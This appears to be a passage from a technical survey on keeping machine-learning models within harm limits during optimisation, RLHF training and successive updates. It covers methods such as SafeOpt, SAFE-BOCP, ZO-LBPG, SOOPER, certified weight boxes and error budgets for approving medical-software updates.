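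A developer who is tuning a dial may have no likelihood ratios to use. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, keep SafeOpt's Gaussian process but assume nothing about the harm function. In exchange, they let a chosen share α of the tests exceed the harm limit. The three methods make quite different promises:

| Method | What it must know about harm | What it guarantees |
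|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | A bound on the RKHS norm | With high probability, no test exceeds the limit |
| Conformal policy control | The maximum, B | Expected harm is at most slightly above the limit |
| SAFE-BOCP | A safe starting set | At most a share α of tests exceed the limit |

The SAFE-BOCP algorithm approves any setting whose upper bound is within the harm limit, but it adjusts the width of the intervals as results come in. It keeps a counter that rises after each unsafe test and falls slightly after each safe one, and the intervals widen as the counter rises. Once the counter reaches 1, the intervals become infinitely wide and only the starting set remains approved.

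With 50 tests, α = 0.3 and the update rate used in most of the experiments, an unsafe test adds about 1.45 to the counter and a safe one subtracts about 0.55. If the counter starts at 0, one unsafe test sends the algorithm back to the starting set. After one safe test there, the intervals extend about 1.6 standard deviations on each side of the estimate. After a second they extend about 0.45, and after a third they have no width, so the algorithm relies on its best estimate alone until the next unsafe test.

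This works even if the Gaussian process is badly wrong, because the algorithm can always return to settings known to be safe. The counter can never rise much above 1, so at most 15 of 50 tests can be unsafe. If the results are noisy, the algorithm counts a test as unsafe unless its result clears the limit by a margin. For 25 tests, 90% confidence and normally distributed noise, that margin is about 2.6 standard deviations. The developer then needs a bound on the noise, which can come from noise samples, but still needs no bound on the harm function.

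In simulations, Zhang and colleagues gave SAFE-BOCP and SafeOpt a kernel length scale three times too long. With α = 0.3, SAFE-BOCP stayed within its permitted rate of unsafe tests throughout and reached 97.5% of the best possible value by the 20th test. SafeOpt is designed to make no unsafe tests, but for much of the run more than 30% of its tests so far had been unsafe. When SafeOpt had the right kernel and a valid norm bound, it made no unsafe tests and reached about 83% of the best value, compared with 84.5% for SAFE-BOCP with α = 0.1.

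They also tested the algorithms on film recommendations for ten users, counting any rating below 4 out of 5 as unsafe. SafeOpt again made unsafe recommendations, while SAFE-BOCP kept the unsafe share within each chosen limit. In a simulated chemical reactor, SAFE-BOCP met its target at every noise level. SafeOpt met its target only when the noise was large, because noisy results made it more cautious.

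An occasional bad film recommendation is acceptable if the search finds better ones. But SAFE-BOCP, like any limit on the share of bad cases, does not account for how severe they are, and safe tests allow more unsafe ones later. The guarantee covers only the share of tests during the search, so the setting the algorithm finally recommends may itself be unsafe. A developer would have to test that setting separately before release, and under the strict rule could not use the algorithm on real patients or users.

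## Can every policy used during training be kept safe?

Training a language model means running many policies before the final one, and under the strict rule each of them has to stay within the harm limit. The usual methods of safety training from human feedback don't achieve this. Chen and colleagues have an algorithm that does, under certain assumptions. Their version of the rule also covers the altered copies that a training method tries out.

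### Why the usual penalty comes too late

In the standard set-up, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) summarises, one model scores answers for helpfulness and another scores them for harm. Training then tries to maximise

average helpfulness − λ · (H − h),

where λ is a penalty weight that is never negative. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price for breaking the limit. After each round the algorithm adds a multiple of H − h to λ, so the price rises while harm is over the limit and falls while it is under. Methods of this kind are called *primal-dual*, after the mathematical names for the two things they adjust, the policy and the price.

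If λ starts at zero, it stays there until harm exceeds the limit, so nothing restrains the policy before then. The correction then lasts too long. Suppose h = 0.10 and the algorithm adds 10 · (H − h) to λ each round. If harm is 0.08, 0.12, 0.14, 0.12 and 0.10 in successive rounds, λ is 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8. Harm is back at the limit, but the penalty is at its peak, so it pushes harm well below the limit. The penalty then falls, and harm rises again.

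Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, attribute the delay to λ being a running sum of past violations. Their faster-reacting version cut the rate of violations by up to 74% on standard benchmarks but didn't eliminate them. When training starts from an unsafe policy, this version tightens the limit gradually, because enforcing the full limit at once makes λ swing more.

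*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) proves that two primal-dual methods converge when people supply the feedback. But its safety guarantee covers only the average over all the policies in a run, so a policy 0.05 below the safety limit cancels out one 0.05 above it.

One of the two methods decides how to update the policy by making a small random change to its parameters and asking people to compare outputs from the changed and unchanged policies. This avoids training a reward model, which the policy might learn to exploit. But it also adds a risk, because the changed policy has to run and may exceed the limit even if the unchanged one doesn't.

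### A penalty that rises before the limit

The algorithm that Chen and colleagues propose is called ZO-LBPG, short for Zeroth-Order Log-Barrier Policy Gradient. With signs converted for harm, it tries to maximise

average helpfulness + η · [ ln(h₁ − H₁) + … + ln(hₘ − Hₘ) ],

where there are m harm measures, each with its own limit, and η is a small positive number. Each difference hᵢ − Hᵢ is a safety margin. As a margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls towards minus infinity, which creates a barrier in front of the limit.

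When the algorithm chooses a direction, it gives harm measure i a weight of η divided by that measure's margin. This weight serves the same purpose as λ. With η = 0.05, the weight is 0.1 at a margin of 0.5, 1 at a margin of 0.05, and 10 at a margin of 0.005. The penalty therefore grows as the policy approaches the limit, before any violation occurs.

A barrier alone isn't enough, because a long step could jump straight over it and the developer knows the margins only from noisy judgments. Each round of ZO-LBPG therefore goes through these steps:

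1. **Estimate the margins.** Generate answers from the current policy and ask several evaluators whether each one is acceptable. Turn the share of "yes" votes into a margin for each answer, average the margins, and subtract an allowance for error.
2. **Try small changes.** For each of a number of these answers, make a separate random change to the policy's parameters. Use the changed policy to generate a second answer to the same prompt with the same random draws.
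3. **Compare.** Ask evaluators which answer in each pair is more helpful and which is less harmful. Use the results to estimate how helpfulness and each harm measure change with the parameters.
4. **Choose a direction.** Combine these estimates, weighting each harm measure by η divided by the lower bound on its margin.
5. **Limit the step.** Move in that direction, but only far enough that no margin can lose more than half its value.

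Step 1 requires knowing how votes relate to margins. In the experiments, an evaluator votes "yes" with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), where x is the answer's margin. If 73% of evaluators accept an answer, its margin is about 1, and if 60% do, it is about 0.4. Real evaluators might agree with one another more than this formula assumes. If 95% of them accepted an answer that was only just inside the limit, the formula would give it a margin of almost 3, and subtracting an allowance for sampling error wouldn't correct this.

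The shared random draws in step 2 keep the two answers identical until the policies first select different tokens, so much of the random variation cancels out of the comparison. Using a separate random change for each pair also matters. Liu and colleagues use the same random change for every pair in a round. Their estimate gives the right direction on average over many rounds, but it can be badly wrong in any one round, so it can't show that the next step is safe.

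For step 5, let α be the lower bound on a margin, β an upper bound on how fast that margin changes in the chosen direction, and M a limit on how sharply the slope itself can change. Over a step of length u, the margin falls by at most βu + Mu²/2. The algorithm keeps u at or below

α / ( √(Mα) + 2β )

for every harm measure, which makes the possible loss at most α/2. With α = 0.20, β = 0.5 and M = 0.5, the longest step is about 0.15 and costs at most 0.08 of the margin. With α = 0.05, the longest step is about 0.04.

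This formula uses β, which the algorithm estimates at the current policy and in the direction it is about to move, whereas the basic expansion step assumes the worst possible slope everywhere. M still has to be supplied separately.

### The guarantee and its premises

Losing at most half the margin per round doesn't by itself keep a policy comfortably inside the limit, since ten halvings leave only a thousandth of the margin. Chen and colleagues prove that the shrinking stops, on three main premises:

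- **A safe start.** The developer knows a starting policy with a positive margin on every harm measure.
- **A smooth policy class.** There are known limits on how fast the log-probability of each output, and its slope, can change as the parameters move. These limits determine both M and the Lipschitz constant L.
- **A way back.** Wherever some of the margins are small, a single direction improves all of them at once, at a rate of at least ℓ.

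The third premise is that a policy close to its limits always has a safe way to move back from them. This would be false if, for a policy close to the limits on both privacy breaches and false medical claims, every change that reduced the breaches also increased the false claims. The developer can't easily check this premise, because it covers every parameter setting, not just those the algorithm visits.

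If the estimates are also accurate enough and η is small enough, then with probability at least 1 − Tδ, all T rounds are safe. Here δ is the permitted failure probability for one round. Every margin stays at or above cη, and every altered copy keeps a margin of at least half that, where

c = 1.5 · ( ℓ / (18 · m · L) )ᵐ.

Since ℓ can't exceed L, the second column in this table shows the best possible case:

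| Number of harm measures, m | c if ℓ = L | c if ℓ = L/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.0012 | 0.000012 |
| 3 | 0.0000095 | 0.0000000095 |
| 5 | 0.00000000025 | 0.0000000000000025 |

The exponent m comes from the proof, which shows that the product of the small margins doesn't fall near the limits, but one margin can still shrink while the others grow.

A tiny margin still counts as safe, so a small c doesn't weaken the guarantee that no policy exceeds a limit. But the number of answers needed per round to measure the margins grows in proportion to 1/c⁴, because the altered copies may differ from the current policy by at most cη/(2L) and the estimates must be precise enough to detect margins of this size. With one harm measure, ℓ = L and the settings of the language-model experiment described below, the paper's formula gives more than a billion billion answers per round,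 compared with the 1,024 used in the experiment.

### How the two kinds of training compared

Chen and colleagues first compared ZO-LBPG with ZPGPD-HF, a method from Liu and colleagues that runs altered policies. They used an artificial decision problem with 6 states, 3 possible actions, 18 policy parameters and 3 harm limits, and simulated the evaluators' votes. Each method ran for 2,000 rounds with each of ten random seeds. Each question got votes from 64 evaluators in the low-noise version and from 8 in the high-noise version.

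| Method | Noise | Policies that broke a limit | Worst margin of any altered copy | Share of possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | low | 0% | +0.052 | 60% |
| ZO-LBPG | high | 0% | +0.048 | 35% |
| ZPGPD-HF | low | 66.6% | −0.192 | 94% |
| ZPGPD-HF | high | 68.9% | −0.242 | 87% |

The last column measures the final policy's progress from the starting policy's reward towards the best reward achievable within the limits. Keeping policies safe during training considerably reduced this progress, especially when feedback was noisy.

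The rival's average margin over the second half of training was close to zero, as its theory predicts. However, it still broke a limit in 33% to 83% of rounds across all the combinations of settings the researchers tried. Giving it the shared random draws lowered this rate only from 66.6% to 64.1%, which suggests that the swings come from the delayed penalty rather than noisy comparisons.

The second experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion parameters. The researchers froze the model and trained an adapter with 8 adjustable values. Helpfulness and harmlessness were each scored from 0 to 5, and there was one harm limit. Over 300 rounds with three seeds, none of ZO-LBPG's policies had an estimated margin below zero, while 43.5% of the rival method's policies did, the lowest at −0.51.

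ZO-LBPG raised helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74, while the rival method averaged 2.94 over its last 100 rounds. Its policies that stayed within the harm limit still averaged 2.86, but a developer could have found them only by also running the unsafe ones. With no harm limit, helpfulness reached 3.52 and the margin fell to about −0.9.

ZO-LBPG had no recorded violations in this experiment, but its smallest estimated margin was 0.025 and the standard error of these estimates was about 0.05, so the policy with that margin may have been slightly over the limit. The altered copies are even harder to check. Each produced a single answer, so the researchers could test only whether the copies in a round were safe on average.

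The theorem doesn't cover either run as a whole. The experiments set δ at 0.05 for 2,000 rounds and at 0.1 for 300 rounds, so the permitted failure probabilities add up to far more than 1. Dividing δ among the rounds would have fixed this and made the theoretical confidence intervals only about 50% wider. The value of M is a bigger problem. The researchers set it at five times the largest curvature they had measured, and in the artificial problem they took those measurements during the training runs. A developer who needs M before the first step can't get it that way without the same circularity that affects estimates of L.

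### The cost in judgments and parameters

The language-model experiment used simulated votes instead of human ones. Two existing models scored each answer for helpfulness and harm, and the researchers turned each score into 256 independent votes. These votes followed the exact formula that ZO-LBPG uses to convert votes back into margins. The experiment shows that the method works despite random disagreement, but it doesn't test what happens if the formula is wrong or if all the evaluators miss the same kind of harm.

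Real evaluators would also be expensive. Each round used 262,144 votes on whether answers were acceptable and another 262,144 on comparisons, which comes to about 157 million votes over the 300 rounds of one training run. At ten cents each, they would cost nearly $16 million. A developer would probably have to use an automated judge for most of the votes.

In theory, getting within ε of the best policy takes a number of votes that grows in proportion to

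ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷,

where d is the number of parameters, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Halving ε multiplies the two terms by 256 and 128. Chen and colleagues point out that the leading term doesn't depend on d, which is true when ε is extremely small. But even with 8 parameters, d⁵ is 32,768, so the second term is larger unless ε is below about 0.00003. Going from 8 parameters to 8,000 would multiply that term by 10¹⁵. An ordinary adapter often has millions.

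The researchers avoided this problem by choosing the 8 parameters carefully. These parameters control how strongly the adapter pushes the model's activations, at four places in the network, along directions that separate unsafe answers from safe ones and more helpful answers from less helpful ones. The researchers found these directions from 512 labelled pairs of answers. When they instead derived directions from the model's weights, changing the parameters altered almost every answer but hardly affected helpfulness or harm. Training was therefore closer to adjusting eight steering strengths than to ordinary fine-tuning, and it could improve the model only in ways that those adjustments allowed.

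### Handing over to a cautious policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* introduces SOOPER, an algorithm that lets a new policy act until continuing might break the limit, then switches to a conservative policy called the *prior*. The prior must be safe but may perform poorly, and it can come from a simulator or from old data.

SOOPER is designed for agents that take a series of actions, each with some cost, and the limit applies to the average total cost of an episode. Before each action, the algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and following the prior policy from then on. If the total is below the limit, the new policy acts. Otherwise, the prior policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

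Suppose the limit is 10 and the agent has incurred a cost of 4 so far. If taking the next action and then following the prior is estimated to add at most 5, the agent can go ahead. If the estimate is 7, the prior takes over. The handover is safe because the check before the previous action included the expected cost of handing over now. The start of the episode has no earlier check, but the prior is assumed to be safe from there.

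The pessimistic estimate comes from a learned model of how the world responds to actions, with a penalty added wherever that model is uncertain. SOOPER also trains the new policy inside this model, where unsafe behaviour harms nobody. A simulated episode ends when the prior would take over, and the policy receives a low estimate of the reward the prior would have obtained. The policy therefore learns to avoid handovers when it can safely do better than the prior. It also receives a bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain, and the resulting data make later estimates less pessimistic. More policies can then run without interruption, so the approved set grows without a separate expansion stage.

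The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, average cost stays within the limit in every episode. A second result shows that the average shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks towards zero over many episodes, as long as the information gain grows slowly enough. Both results assume known Lipschitz constants and a known bound on the RKHS norm of the world's dynamics. Fiedler and colleagues found that nobody could derive this kind of bound in realistic cases. The theory also requires a prior that is safe even though it takes every possible action with some small probability.

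In practice, the researchers replaced the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks and used the disagreement between them to measure uncertainty. In simulated tasks that included walking robots and navigation around hazards, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training and performed at least as well as every other method that did so. In another comparison, it outperformed an earlier log-barrier method.

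The researchers also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, though the limit again applied only to average cost.

Other experiments tested parts of the design. On two tasks, the researchers let simulated episodes continue past the handover point, and the policy kept incurring high costs because it never learned what triggered the prior. On a navigation task, a backup that only braked was also safe, but learning was slower than with a prior that already had some ability to reach the goal.

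ZO-LBPG needs a safe starting policy and small steps, but it doesn't require predicting what users or the world will do next. SOOPER allows much bolder policies, but only if the harm from an action can be predicted beforehand and the prior can still recover afterwards. SOOPER is therefore better suited to agents that can still undo a mistake than to chatbots that answer users directly. The same is true of GoSafe, which switched robots to a backup controller.

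## Can a whole region of model weights be certified at once?

The algorithms in the last section check each new policy as they reach it. Before anyone proposes an update, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues calculate a region of weights around the current model in which every model meets a stated requirement. Training can then use any data and any algorithm, as long as the weights stay inside the region.

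Point-by-point expansion needs a Lipschitz constant, but certifying a whole region doesn't, because it derives the limit on harm from the network's arithmetic. Harm may jump somewhere in weight space, as long as the certified region ends before the jump.

### The region and the projection

Let θ be the current weights. A *locally invariant domain* is a connected set T of weight vectors that contains θ and satisfies

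H(θ') ≤ h for every θ' in T.

If the current model θ is within the limit, the set containing only θ qualifies, but it permits no updates. Enlarging the region may improve the best result that training can reach inside it, and cannot worsen it. But finding the largest region would mean searching over every connected shape in a space with one dimension per weight, which is intractable.

Checking even a simple shape exactly is very hard. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studies boxes, in which each weight has its own lower and upper limit. For a common type of network, deciding whether every model in a box is safe is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has no real solution. The difficulty comes from multiplying uncertain weights by values that also depend on uncertain weights, and it remains even if the box is very narrow.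 Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound on harm instead of its exact maximum, which gives a region that is safe but may be smaller than necessary.

Once the region is known, *projection* makes any training method safe by moving the proposed weights to the nearest point in the region. For a box, this means setting any weight outside its limits to the nearer limit. If the developer projects after every training step, the intermediate models also stay within the harm limit. Projection works even if the training data are malicious, though the model may then learn nothing useful.

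### Bounding the outputs of every model in a box

The bound comes from *interval bound propagation*, which sends a test input through the network with a range in place of each number:

1. **Multiply.** For each weight and the value it multiplies, take the smallest and largest products that their ranges allow.
2. **Add.** Sum the lower ends and the upper ends separately.
3. **Activate.** Apply the unit's activation function to both ends. This is valid if the function never decreases.
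4. **Repeat.** Continue through the layers to get a range for the score of each possible answer.
5. **Assume the worst.** Give the correct answer its lowest score and every other answer its highest. If the correct answer still wins, every model in the box gets this input right.

The share of test inputs that fail the last step is an upper bound on the test error of every model in the box. The calculation takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

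The bound can be much too high, because the ranges don't record how values depend on one another. If w lies between 1 and 2, then w − w is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. *Zonotopes*, shapes that can be slanted, record some of these dependencies. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the example of points with x = y, both between 0 and 1. They form a diagonal line, but the smallest box containing them is the whole square. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) uses zonotopes to enclose all the models that training might produce from uncertain data. The framework of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also allows zonotopes, but their experiments use boxes.

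### A classifier with one weight

Suppose a filter gives each message a score x and blocks it if w · x is greater than 1. The current weight is w = 1, and the filter may make mistakes on at most 20% of ten test messages. Four of the messages are so clear that the filter gets them right at every weight considered here. The other six are as follows:

| Score x | Should the filter block it? | Correct if |
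|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | w is above 0.5 |
| 1.25 | yes | w is above 0.8 |
| 0.8 | yes | w is above 1.25 |
| 0.625 | no | w is at most 1.6 |
| 0.5 | no | w is at most 2 |
| 0.4 | no | w is at most 2.5 |

At w = 1 the filter makes one mistake, on the message with a score of 0.8. Checking each weight between 0.5 and 2.5 separately shows that the filter never makes more than two mistakes.

Interval bound propagation can't certify that whole range, because it finds the worst weight for each message separately. The filter gets each of the four middle messages wrong at some weight between 0.5 and 2.5, so the bound is 40%, although no single weight causes more than two of those mistakes. The method can certify the range from 0.5 to 1.6 or from 0.8 to 2, but not both together. If the developer chooses the second range, which is slightly wider, and a training step moves w to 2.3, projection moves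 it back to 2.

### Making the box useful

With millions of weights, an algorithm has to search for a good box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues maximise

size of the box + λ · (h − upper bound on harm),

alternating between adjusting the edges of the box and adjusting the penalty weight λ. This is a primal-dual method like those in the last section, which let harm exceed the limit during training. Here that does no damage, because nobody deploys a model from an unfinished box, and a final calculation checks the finished one. The search needs a harm measure that changes smoothly, so it uses the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The final check uses actual accuracy.

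A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one. In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 rounds, but the boxes that allowed the best performance on the next task had appeared early. Later rounds mostly widened the ranges allowed for weights that hardly affected the output, while the weights that mattered for the next task had little room to move. The researchers therefore save several boxes along the way and choose among them when an update arrives.

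A small sample of data from the next task helps even more, because it shows which weights need room to change. In a test on handwritten digits, accuracy on the second task was 20% with an ordinary box and at best 39% with improved versions that didn't use a sample. It reached 73% when the researchers used a sample to choose which weights to free and froze the other 82.5%. Results for the improved versions varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 25 percentage points.

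### Adding requirements

When a model learns several tasks in turn, each task has its own requirement and its own region of weights. A model whose weights lie in all the regions meets all the requirements, so the developer takes the intersection of the regions. If the regions are boxes, the intersection runs from the highest lower limit to the lowest upper limit for each weight.

Suppose the filter learns a second task within its range of 0.8 to 2 and ends at w = 1.8, and the second requirement holds from 1.5 to 3. Later updates must keep w between 1.5 and 2 to meet both requirements. Each new task can narrow this range but never widen it, so after enough tasks there may be no room left to learn.

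If the developer has kept the old test messages, they can instead calculate a new box around w = 1.8. For the first requirement, the range from 1.25 to 2.5 now passes with two possible mistakes. The second requirement narrows this to 1.5 to 2.5, which includes some weights that the first box excluded. The approved set can therefore grow in steps here too, but only if the developer still has the old data.

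### From test messages to a probable guarantee

So far, the proof covers only the ten test messages. To extend it to the whole population of messages, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add an error term from Hoeffding's inequality. They can cover every model in the box with one application of the inequality if each message scores 1 when any model in the box might get it wrong, and 0 otherwise. The average score plus the error term bounds every model's true error rate at once.

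With ten messages and δ = 0.001, a measured bound of 20% becomes 79%. With 10,000 messages it becomes 21.9%, so the developer would need a measured bound of at most 18.1% to certify a limit of 20%.

This reasoning holds only if the box was chosen without looking at the test sample. An algorithm that widens a box until it only just passes will favour boxes whose harm happens to be understated in the sample, as with the boldest candidate policies in an earlier section. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for test data held out from training, but their printed algorithm uses the same dataset to train the model and calculate the box. It would be safer to choose the boxes with one sample, certify them with a fresh one, and divide δ among all the boxes saved.

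### InterContiNet and the experiments

The closest earlier method is InterContiNet, from *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022). It starts with a large box of weights that may be unsafe and shrinks it until the guaranteed accuracy reaches a chosen share of the model's current accuracy. Each new task's box must lie inside the previous one.

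In one experiment on images of clothing, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task. Requiring it to keep 95% of that accuracy gave a certified minimum of about 90.5% throughout later training. Requiring only 5% gave a certified minimum below 5%, but actual accuracy on the first task stayed above 90%. The certified minimum can therefore be far below the model's actual accuracy. It also covers only the training images, with no correction for sampling error.

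Learning new tasks inside the boxes was difficult. When one classifier learned all ten handwritten digits, two at a time, InterContiNet reached a final average accuracy of 40.7%. Ordinary training in the same order reached 19.0%, and training on all the digits together reached 98.5%. Learning without Forgetting, a method that gives no guarantee, reached 49.4%.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their own method in four settings:

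| Experiment | Fixed part of the model | Part inside the box | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | none | two convolutional layers with 8 channels each, and a dense layer | accuracy on earlier digits |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | ResNet18, an image network | the final classifier | accuracy on earlier categories |
| Hate speech | a model that turns text into numbers | one linear layer | accuracy on the first dataset, averaged over the two classes |
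| Sentiment in several languages | a model that turns text into numbers | one linear layer | accuracy on English, averaged over the three classes |

On the digits, the new method was competitive with methods that offer no guarantee. InterContiNet's boxes often collapsed, leaving the weights almost no room to change. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds with the new method, 70 with InterContiNet and 16 with ordinary training. With 15,000 stored examples, the new method outperformed A-GEM, which also reuses old data, on the hardest version of the problem. The researchers left out *HINT* (2024), which uses a second network to generate the boxes, because nothing strictly prevents updates to that network from breaking earlier guarantees.

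For hate speech, the researchers trained a linear layer on one dataset, certified a box around its weights, and then updated it on each of five other datasets. They repeated this with text models from five companies. Accuracy on the new data was sometimes slightly lower than without the box, and sometimes matched or beat that of a standard method for reducing forgetting. In the multilingual test, they updated a classifier trained on English. With three of the text models, the results were similar to the standard method's. The paper plots the certified accuracies but doesn't list them, and describes those for the text classifiers as conservative but non-trivial.

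### How far this is from a large language model

The last two experiments use fixed language models only to turn text into numbers. The certified part is a classifier with a few thousand weights, and it writes no text. It could serve as a content filter, but certifying it doesn't make updates to the language model safe.

The main obstacle is that the ranges widen from layer to layer. If a unit adds up 4,000 inputs of size 1 and each weight can change by up to 0.001, its output can change by up to 4. The next layer starts with ranges that wide and widens them further. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in deep networks the early layers may become effectively frozen, leaving only the last few free to learn. In text generation, even a tight bound on each token's probability also becomes loose over a long answer.

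Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, certified changes to real language models, but only in the output layer. They calculated how far a set of changes could reduce the most likely token's lead over the others. In OLMoE-1B-7B, they found 27,550 weights whose signs could flip in any combination. Tests on 8,192 new pieces of text showed, with 98.33% confidence, that the chance of any permitted combination changing a prediction was at most 0.26%. But these weights are a tiny share of the model's roughly 7 billion, and a certificate that predictions stay the same is of little use to a developer who wants the model to learn something new.

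Keeping a large model's weights inside a box is much easier than certifying that the box is safe. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) confined updates to boxes covering 24 billion weights of a 27-billion-parameter model. The boxes guarantee only that rounding the updated weights gives back the original compressed file, and the paper doesn't claim that the original safety tests still apply. In one experiment on a smaller model, projecting the weights into the box after training had gone badly wrong didn't repair the model. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 2.1 million, compared with about 11 for a working version.

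### Harms outside the requirement

Suppose a hate-speech filter has a certified accuracy of 85% on one dataset. An update inside the box could still make it block far more harmless messages in a dialect that is rare in the dataset. The developer can add a requirement for that dialect and intersect the regions, but only after thinking of the problem and collecting test data for it.

Freezing the weights that a method identifies with one dataset may leave a model unprotected against other harms. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested methods that try to find a few weights on which all kinds of harm depend, running each method with ten different sets of harmful requests. Of all the weights or units that a method selected with at least one set, it usually selected only 28% to 72% with all ten, and in the worst case only 1%.

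The requirement itself may also be wrong. *Spec2Weights* (2026), a paper on certifying small networks written by language models, gives the example of an outdated tax schedule. A network that follows the schedule perfectly gets a valid certificate but calculates the wrong tax.

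## Do approvals stay valid as they accumulate?

An approval rule can be reliable in a single round and still fail over many. Suppose a developer proposes 50 monthly updates, all of which would exceed the harm limit. If each test uses fresh data and has a 5% chance of passing a harmful update, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The proof that the approved set stays safe requires all the confidence bounds to hold at once, but the 5% error rate applies to each bound separately.

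### Sharing out the permitted error

The developer can treat the permitted failure probability δ as a budget for the whole series and give round t the share

δₜ = 6δ / (π²t²).

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … approaches π²/6, so the shares never add up to more than δ, however long the series goes on. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the tests are independent. With δ = 0.05 and Hoeffding's inequality, the cost is as follows:

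| Round | Permitted error in that round | Tests for an error term of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | about 17,500 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | about 40,500 |
| 50 | 0.000012 | about 56,600 |
| 1,000 | 0.00000003 | about 86,500 |

Without a budget, each round would take about 15,000 tests, or about 750,000 over 50 rounds. The budget raises that total to 2.4 million. A developer who knows there will be exactly 50 rounds can give each an equal share of 0.001, which lowers the total to 1.7 million but leaves none of the budget for a 51st round. SafeOpt needs no separate budget because its multiplier β already covers every round.

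The budget makes approval harder when test cases are scarce. With 500 patients per round, the error term is 0.055 without a budget and 0.106 in round 50 with one. Under a 10% limit, no update could then be approved using Hoeffding's inequality, even if all 500 results were harmless. With the exact binomial bound, 500 harmless results in that round would still certify a harm rate below 2.3%.

### Small losses that the rule allows

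An error budget doesn't help if the approval rule allows each version to be slightly worse than the last. For example, a developer might approve any update whose harm is at most 0.5 percentage points above that of the previous version. Even with perfect measurement, 20 such updates can raise harm by 10 points, from 5% to 15%. With a fixed limit of 10%, the developer would have to reject the eleventh update.

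Drug researchers call this kind of decline *bio-creep*. It can occur when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the one before. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem in software that diagnoses disease. They measured its sensitivity, the share of sick people it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. An update was acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other. They compared six approval policies. Two were extremes, approving every update and approving none. The other four test each update first:

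- Baseline compares each update with the original version.
- Reset compares it with the version now in use.
- BAC (short for "bad approval count") compares it with every version approved so far. It also keeps the expected number of bad approvals at or below 0.2 in any window of about 15 time steps.
- BABR ("bad approval and benchmark ratios") works like BAC but permits more errors after real progress. The developer earns extra error budget whenever a version proves superior to the previous benchmark.

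Baseline and Reset test each update at a 5% error rate, with no budget across updates. BAC and BABR give each update a share of a budget, and they can use the full share for each comparison with an earlier version because they make the comparisons in order, from oldest to newest, and stop at the first failure. An update is wrongly approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail, and the chance of that is at most the update's share, however many comparisons follow.

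In one simulation, the proposals got slowly worse over 200 time steps. Each was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures took turns. Every update therefore improved something, but each pair of updates cost 1.25 points on both measures. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. These are the averages over 50 runs:

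| Policy | Slow decline: updates approved | Slow decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: updates approved | Rise and fall: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |
| Baseline | 1.2 | 77.9% | 42.4 | 74.9% |
| Reset | 8.9 | 71.5% | 2.7 | 80.1% |
| BAC | 1.0 | 77.8% | 1.9 | 79.9% |
| BABR | 0.9 | 77.7% | 1.9 | 79.9% |

Reset lost about 7 points each of sensitivity and specificity in the slow-decline simulation. Baseline did badly in the other simulation because the original version was weak, so an update could be much worse than the current version and still pass.

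A fixed harm limit has the same weakness as Baseline. If updates reduce harm from 8% to 2%, later ones can raise it to 10% without breaking the limit. A developer who wants to keep the improvement has to lower the limit h after each success or add a comparison with the best version so far.

Caution also delays good updates. When every proposal was 4 points better than the current version on both measures, average sensitivity over the run was 79.0% for a policy that approved everything, 77.1% for Reset and 75.7% for BABR. BAC and BABR also regain their error budget as old tests drop out of the window, so their guarantee doesn't cover the whole history. Over 200 steps, BAC's limit allows roughly 2.5 bad approvals. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that controlling errors indefinitely would hold back many good updates. They suggest that experts review the software thoroughly every couple of years,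 with automatic approval in between.

### Testing on the same data again

BAC and BABR test on newly collected data. But labelled medical cases are expensive, so a developer may want to reuse one test set for many updates. Reuse breaks the assumption that the test cases are independent of the model being tested, because when the developer chooses the next update in response to a test result, that update depends on the test set.

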